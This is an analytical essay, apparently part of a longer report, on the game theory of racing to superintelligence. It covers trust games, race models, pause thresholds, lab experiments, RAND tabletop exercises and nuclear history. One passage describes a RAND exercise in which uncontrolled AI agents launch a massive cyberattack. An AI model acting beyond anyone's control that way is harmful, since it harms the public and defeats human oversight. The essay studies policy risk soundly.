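This is a trust game, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare goes hungry. A's best choice is now to do whatever B does, so the outcome is stable if both pause or if both race.

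In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it is certain the other will comply, so a treaty needs penalties large enough to cancel that gain. In a trust game, each side wants to comply as long as it is confident enough that the other will, so a treaty mainly needs a way to provide that confidence.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a test of which game describes AI. Suppose winning is worth 1, a mutual pause is worth 0, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −D. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, racing against a rival that pauses is worth (1 − q) − qD. This is worse than a mutual pause once q exceeds 1/(1 + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes 10 percent.

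The essay points out that this test does not include how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of losing can't turn a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the fear still makes a pause harder to reach. With a 15 percent risk, D = 9, and losing as bad as winning is good, a state does better by pausing only if it is at least about 63 percent sure that its rival will pause too. If losing is five times as bad, it must be about 84 percent sure.

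### How a race wears down safety

States and companies can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its safety level is the chance that the project succeeds rather than ending in a disaster for everyone.

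For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A successful project is worth 1 to the team that builds it and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. With μ set at 2, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

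| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

As expected, less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Less obviously, knowing rivals' capabilities can also make it more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. If enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 1 chooses complete safety, while one with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to reduce safety that much.

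Knowing more is not always worse, even in this model. If μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more general exception by letting luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A state's chance of winning depends on its score k (again capability minus safety), its rival's score, and decisiveness m:

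chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

As m grows without limit, the state with the best score always wins, as in the earlier model. In the case Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because states that discover a wide gap relax, while states that discover a narrow gap gain less by cutting corners.

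They illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but four cases for four combinations of conditions hardly test it.

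Both models show how dangerous a race becomes once everyone has entered it. They can't be used to determine whether states would refuse to race, because in both, every player has to take part and a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest.

### A model in which states can pause

Roussel and colleagues made both of the missing changes. Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses, and it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than even the worst defeat. It has five quantities:

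- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when a state gains nothing by being first, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory, which is 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh capability in deciding who wins.
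- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, a 15 percent risk that the researchers base on surveys of AI experts.

The expected payoff of state i against state j is:

EU(i) = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracket is a state's expected payoff if it wins. Its victory is safe with probability s and catastrophic otherwise. The second bracket is its expected payoff if its rival wins. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe caused by the rival is as bad for the state as one it causes itself. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability and loses the same amount in safety.

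Take two equally capable states, winner-takes-all stakes (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. A state that races alone then wins 82 percent of the time, and each state's expected payoffs for three values of C are as follows:

| C | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

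The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a trust game when C is 4. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because a second racer would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

Two thresholds separate these games. C measures how bad a state considers a loss of control relative to how good it considers a safe victory, with defeat valued at zero. Once C exceeds about 1.59, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Once C exceeds about 8.86, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

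Raising σ to 0.2 lowers a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 percent. Each state then gives up less by pausing, so the thresholds fall to about 0.76 and 2.16. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect. With W at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.81 and 5.91.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, which requires a gap between the states, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it has a chance to overtake a careful rival and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to forgo that chance.

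Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The leader now pauses whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.35, but the laggard joins the pause only when C exceeds about 3.56. Between these values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is subversion. Above 3.56 a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, whereas two equal states would still face a trust problem until C reached 8.86. A clear lead can therefore make a pause easier if the laggard is frightened enough or gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* proposes such an exchange, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

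The "moratorium" in this model is a slower and safer route to superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the 0.50 in the table is each state's chance of a safe victory. Neither state can choose a world without superintelligence. Two equal states would prefer such a world to the safe contest only if each valued it more than half as much as a safe victory, and nothing in the model indicates whether they do.

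The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which is optimistic. If a pause left a 5 percent risk, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.59 to about 2.0. In the formula, σ is uncertainty about who wins, because the two chances of winning always add up to 1. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

### When either state's haste endangers both

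In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar division with a simpler model. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Their model is about AGI, but it does not depend on how intelligent the AI is.

Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

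(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game if c is larger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, for example, the left side is 2, and the danger has to cost each country more than that before they can sustain an agreement.

In this model, no danger is great enough to make a country hold back alone. Once its rival accelerates, a country incurs c whatever it does, so it may as well improve its chance of coming first. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because the danger in their model depends on how careful the winner was, and a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe. Which model is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first superintelligence could stop any later one, the danger would depend on the winner's care. If several developers each released a dangerous system, one country's restraint would not protect anyone, including itself. *Equilibrium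 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, let such risks accumulate and found that this could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and her co-authors also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from the AI they have. Call a country's interim return r₁ if both are careful and r₂ if it alone accelerates. Mutual care is then stable, even without any threat of punishment, if

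(1 − p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p × (r₁ − r₂)

A long wait for AGI makes the agreement easier to sustain if careful development has the higher payoff in the meantime, but harder if acceleration does, as it may where customers want the newest model. Countries can overcome this difficulty by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If the wait is long enough, the threat works whenever countries get a higher payoff from both being careful than from both accelerating.

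But p falls as AGI approaches, and a country has little to fear from later punishment when few rounds are left. The threat of punishment could therefore hold an agreement together for years and fail just before AGI arrives. Only the danger itself could then sustain the agreement.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a fair account of the case for racing, which it opposes. That case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or soon will be.

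Someone who accepts all four can take the danger seriously and still race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, gives an example. In the example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares only about survival will build, because a 10 percent risk of disaster is lower than a 20 percent risk.

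Two writers quoted in the philosophy teacher's essay give further reasons to doubt that a treaty would help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI speeds up its own development, which makes breaking an agreement very tempting. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can hold weapons in reserve to retaliate, whereas a country that has agreed not to build superintelligence would have none to respond with if a rival built it in secret.

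The best argument for racing seems to me to come from the formal models, in which a lead makes it easier to be careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. In Roussel's, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause while its rival races, at levels of danger where two equal states would have to race. If these models are right, a country that dislikes risk should get well ahead early and use its lead to be cautious later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a related argument, that researchers working on how to control AI need capable systems to study and to help with the work.

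This argument holds only if the lead lasts and the leader is willing to use it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would last. They report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, and that keeping out the best-resourced states would require level 5. A rival can wipe out a lead that cost billions by stealing the model. If new generations of models arrive sooner, safety researchers also have less time to study each one.

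The assumption that a rival is already racing matters most, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, racing is the best response to a rival that races. It is also the assumption that a country can most easily make true by acting on it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint may cause China to start racing. In the 10-against-20 example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would reverse the American decision.

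Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, a rival has grounds to attack the project before it is finished. The owner could also lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever commanded it at home could overthrow democracy. They conclude that rational states face a trust game and would prefer mutual restraint.

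Their conclusion follows only if these dangers are large enough. They claim that any non-negligible risk is enough, but in Roussel's model, two equal states with a 15 percent risk and C at 1 are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables have a similar problem. After setting out the dangers, they lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 but leave racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, so racing remains the better choice whatever the other side does. A more dangerous mutual race gives both sides more reason to want an agreement, but each still has reason to break it unless winning alone also becomes less attractive.

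### Is the winner's advantage so large?

That is why so much depends on W. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a very long lead. A country whose AI is at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

A nuclear-armed state that lost the race would also keep its missiles, unless the winner found a way to disable them. According to Rendall and his co-authors, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon's chapter is in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In the same collection, Sarah Kreps disagrees with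 most critics of racing and argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

Nobody can measure W in advance, so governments will act on what they believe about it, but they can also change it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself better able to withstand an adversary's AI, rather than race or restrict the pace of progress. In the models' terms, this resilience lowers W by making second place less disastrous, which weakens both sides' motive to race.

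A threat of sabotage also weakens the motive to race, by making first place harder to reach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (who now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs) proposed a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each state would therefore have little to gain by trying.

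Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Rendall and his co-authors note that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state may wait too long for proof, or start a war by striking a project on suspicion when it was years from success. Katzke and Futerman, writing before the proposal appeared, saw the same logic as a danger of racing. An attacker might wrongly expect a limited strike to stay limited. Even if deterrence works, a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, so rivals would have to maintain the threat for as long as anyone wanted to try again.

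### The unilateralist's curse

Superintelligence could also be built without any rivalry, through a mechanism that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016 and called the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, and each goes ahead if they honestly judge the action to be a good idea. The action then happens even if only the most optimistic of them favors it.

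Suppose building superintelligence would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and developers' estimates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly think it beneficial about 16 percent of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would make the mistake about 1 percent of the time.

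Unlike a race, the unilateralist's curse does not require developers to fear one another. It requires only that they disagree, so ending hostility between states would not remove it. Developers can reduce the curse by sharing evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The information that can make a race more dangerous is of a different kind, namely knowledge of how close a rival is.

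The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Developers who read the same papers and hire from the same laboratories may make the same mistakes, and having fewer developers would then protect us less than calculated. A ban also binds optimistic developers, but only if it reaches every developer able to build superintelligence.

### Unitary states, known payoffs and verifiable pauses

Most of the models treat a country as one player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy that serves the country over decades. A company's chief executive can also gain a great deal from a race that leaves the country worse off. But restraint can be easier to achieve in a model that divides a country into its parts, because the US government can forbid two American companies caught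 in a prisoner's dilemma to race, while no authority can do the same to the United States and China.

The models also assume that players know the payoffs, and RAND's assumes that both countries judge them alike. Disagreement can prevent a pause. Suppose that two equally capable states face winner-takes-all stakes with σ = 0.1, and that one rates the harm from losing control at 4 while the other rates it at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have paused with a like-minded rival, but 4 is well below the 8.86 needed for it to pause while its rival races, so it races too. A government that wants a pause therefore has to persuade its rival to share its worry, and the rival may suspect a trick. We need surveys and official statements to tell whether governments are becoming more worried, because the models can't show this.

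Finally, each state needs some way to tell whether the other has paused. Katzke and Futerman point out that in a trust game this evidence need not be perfect. Roussel's formula gives the confidence each state needs, which falls as the states' fear of the technology rises. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each must be about 79 percent confident that the other is pausing if C is 2, but only about 31 percent if C is 4.

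Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to provide that confidence, since building superintelligence would require huge data centres visible from space. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. Satellites also can't show whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or training the next model. Inspectors would have to look inside to find out, and states dislike inspections that expose their other secrets.

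Inspection could also bring back the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found when competitors know too much about each other's progress. Inspectors who check a pause may learn how close each state is to superintelligence. If the states learn this too and the pause then breaks down, two states that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners. An inspection agency could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each state is complying.

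## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises

Game-theoretic models assume that players choose whatever benefits them most. Real people may cooperate where a model predicts a race, or race where it predicts a pause. Economists test for this by paying volunteers to play games with the same structure, while policy researchers ask officials and experts to act out an imagined crisis. Experiments on AI races are rare, and the most informative evidence about shared dangers comes from climate change research.

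### Holding back from a shared danger

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups can hold back from something that would hurt all their members. They randomly assigned 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to 40 groups of ten. The instructions never mentioned the climate, so the results could apply to any danger that begins once a group crosses a threshold.

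Each student could contribute to a common project up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, a disaster cost every member 15 euros. Before playing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

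With a known threshold of 150 chips, this is a trust game. If the other nine students give 15 chips each, a student who gives nothing saves 5.25 euros but loses 15 euros. Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the students knew. In some groups, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss after the game, between 10 and 20 euros. In others, the wheel set the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, and in the remaining groups it set both.

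| What was uncertain | Average pledge (chips) | Average contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Students who knew the threshold nearly always avoided disaster, even when they didn't know how bad it would be. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 gave so little that disaster was certain, and the other four reduced its probability only to between 80 and 93 percent. Yet students in these 20 groups had pledged slightly more than the others. About four in five of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of the students who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged.

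The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. This turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a chip that costs the giver 1 euro returns only 20 cents to the giver, including the usual 5 cents, but 2 euros to the group as a whole.

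By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip would repay its giver only if the range were less than about 16 chips wide. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several experiments with the same pattern, and adds that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. In another Magdeburg experiment, uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't even know the odds of each possible threshold. That case is the closest to superintelligence, since nobody can give reliable odds for how capable AI must become before its developers lose control of it.

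These results are compatible with the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which more uncertainty makes a pause easier, because the model concerns a different kind of uncertainty. In the model, the uncertainty is about who would win, which makes extra speed less useful. In Magdeburg, it was about where disaster begins, and extra restraint gained each student little, so they had less reason to hold back. States racing towards superintelligence face both kinds of uncertainty, one making a pause easier and the other making it harder.

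Agreeing on a cautious limit would not be enough to solve the problem. About a third of the students facing an unknown threshold proposed a total of 200 chips, which was certain to meet it. If everyone had given 20 chips, each would have gone home with 30 euros, compared with 16 if nobody had given any. They failed because nothing held them to the target. States could do better if they agreed on a limit they could check and penalised anyone who exceeded it.

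States might also do better than the students because there are fewer of them. An expensive chip was worth 2 euros to the group, so each of the ten students got back 20 cents. If two players shared the 2 euros, each would get back 1 euro, which is what the chip cost. Two governments that together control most of the danger therefore have less reason than ten would to leave the work to others. But one defector can still be enough to make a group fail. In both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single student gave far less than they had pledged.

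### A paid race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and told them that they represented rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won £2, and players who finished level shared it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of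 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Someone who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds would face a 45 percent risk in the most dangerous version.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that participants would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both versions. When the maximum was 10 percent, participants chose it 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that version later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

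The effect may be missing partly because a little cheating carried little risk in every version. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from about £1.18 to £1.99. With a maximum of 60 percent, the risk is only slightly lower, at 7 percent. This would explain why people were tempted to cheat in both versions, but not why they did so in more than half of the rounds.

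The rival's last move predicted participants' choices better than the level of risk did. In the researchers' fullest model, a participant who had just played safe and was about level with the rival had 83 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just done so. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for general differences between pairs, the increase was about 33 percent and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction of the effect fits a trust game, but its size is uncertain.

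The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048). That result is no longer significant if the regression omits the participant's first-round choice. When both had chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to stay unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The experiment doesn't establish that fear of falling behind drives recklessness, though it may well do so.

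The game also leaves out the main reason for a pause, which is that losing control of a superintelligence could harm everyone. In the game, a setback cost the winner money but did no harm to the rival. Competitors in a real race might therefore be more cautious than the players were, if both sides believed in the danger.

Every pair read the same instructions about a race, so the experiment can't show whether the word "race" made people more reckless. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies this framing for AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from policy documents that talk of an arms race weakens support for international coordination. Its evidence includes a Chinese position paper on AI governance that endorses responsible development in general terms but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. A government could take that position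 out of self-interest, whether or not it described AI development as a race. Researchers could test the effect of the wording directly and cheaply by giving half the pairs the same payoffs in neutral language, as Barrett and Dannenberg did with climate change.

### Officials and experts in an imagined crisis

Role-play exercises use better-informed players and richer situations, but give up most of the control of an experiment. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and became a more structured tabletop game the next year. Players represent states and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all seeking radically transformative AI. Three lead facilitators, questioned in a structured way by an independent party, drew lessons from the games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Facilitators' recollections can show how a race might unfold, but are a poor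 basis for estimating how often people race or cooperate. Because the game gives every player the goal of building the technology, it can't show whether they would have chosen that goal themselves.

RAND's exercises put the players in a single government. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people RAND has selected for their careers and knowledge spend two hours responding to a crisis in two stages. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

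Players disagreed about what to do, and their recommendations depended on two judgements. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Roussel and colleagues call these two quantities the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control, and the players disagreed about both even though they had received the same briefing.

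We can't infer from six discussions among invited Americans how common each view would be in a real cabinet. The scenario also fixed China's decision before play began, so players could recommend an understanding with China but couldn't find out whether China would accept one. The exercise can therefore show why a government might want a pause, but not whether two governments would agree on one.

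Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another report called *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of an exercise in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and players later learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control caused it. The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and the responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible with one another. The players wanted much faster ways to establish the cause. These results give some reason to doubt that a disaster would bring countries together, because a government that mistakes an AI accident for a Chinese attack may speed up its own AI programme.

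RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the first stage, criminals exploited an AI model that had government backing, which gave ministers some influence over its developer. In the second, ministers lost that influence when an equally capable open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run. This identifies a problem for any agreement among a few leading developers, which would fail if an outsider released an equally capable model. The designers chose the events in the scenario, so they aren't a finding about how officials behave.

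By October 2025 RAND had run 52 such sessions, using nine scenarios, and *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". More sessions will help show which arguments come up repeatedly, but they won't make the exercises forecasts.

### Attitudes to risk and beliefs about danger

In both experiments, a person's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In Magdeburg, 58 to 65 percent of the students in each version were risk-averse, but they gave no more or less than the rest. Fernández Domingos and Han had participants choose among six gambles before the race, and the choice did not reliably predict who would play unsafe. If this holds for governments, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one may matter less than changing what each side expects the other to do.

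Leaders' beliefs about the danger may still matter, since RAND's players acted on how dangerous they thought AGI was. Someone who generally dislikes gambling may race if they think the technology is safe, and a habitual gambler may stop if they expect it to kill them. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore change their choices even if their leaders' appetite for risk stays the same.

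Stakes of £2 or 15 euros are tiny compared with national survival, and it's hard to know which way this distorts the results. A president has more to lose than any volunteer from a catastrophe, but also from defeat. Presidents can also use spies and inspectors to check on a rival, and threaten penalties if it cheats. The Magdeburg students were anonymous, played for money only once after five practice rounds, and had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. When the threshold was unknown, none of their 20 groups escaped disaster, compared with 18 of 20 when it was known. This is strong evidence that voluntary promises are not enough, but much weaker evidence about a treaty with inspections and penalties, which the students didn't have.

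## Historical cases of technologies that were built, delayed or refused

Governments and scientists have faced choices about atomic bombs, engineered germs and edited embryos that were similar to the choice the students in Magdeburg faced, but with far more at stake than the 15 euros the students stood to lose. Their decisions can test the claim that people build every valuable technology about as soon as they can. A few decades of refusal would refute that claim, but not the weaker one that people build every valuable technology eventually.

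### How researchers find the cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Dropping a product because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, then picked promising ones to study.

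AI Impacts has investigated three cases: nuclear power; geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight; and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more cases, from airships to fracking, as plausible but not investigated. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gave her own list and presented the economic value of its entries as guesses. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has about 160 candidates and warns that many need much more analysis. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, he asks whether people could delay or give up a dangerous technology if their long-term future required it.

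These lists can't show how often people decline to build dangerous and tempting technologies, because nobody knows how many such technologies they seriously considered. Declining 160 would make restraint normal if they had considered 200, but rare if they had considered 20,000. To find the rate, a historian would have to pick a year such as 1950, list every technology that experts then thought feasible and valuable, and follow each one to the present. AI Impacts and Maas instead searched for cases of restraint.

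Lists of abandoned technologies probably miss many cases, because abandoned projects leave few traces. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It was never built, and few people have heard of it. The lists may also include technologies that were not good enough. Electric cars sold well in America around 1900 and then nearly vanished. Bad batteries would explain this at least as well as the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, which some historians blame.

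Secrecy also distorts the record, because a government that hides a programme looks like one that has none. In 1980, for example, the Soviet Union claimed to have given up biological weapons but was secretly developing them, so a count based on governments' own statements would have wrongly included it among the states that had stopped.

### The atomic bomb

The United States and Britain began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans could. The Americans moved from research to production in 1942. At about the same time the Germans, who understood much the same physics, decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody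 else was likely to build one.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while any doubt remained. Little doubt remained after November 1944, when an Allied intelligence team searched Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, later called the documents it found there irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

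The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944, and no other scientist there followed him. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used.

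This is one man's memory after forty years, but the dates support it. The work would not have started without a rival's programme, but it continued after that programme ended. By the time the rival dropped out, the project had its own plants, staff and budget, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. Proof that China had stopped working on superintelligence would remove the main American argument for building it, but American developers might well find others.

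### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against building a hydrogen bomb, although they expected it to work. The commission had asked them whether to make an all-out effort to build the weapon, known as the "Super", after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, years earlier than most American experts had expected. The commission's memorandum to President Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, describes a weapon that would obliterate 100 square miles or more.

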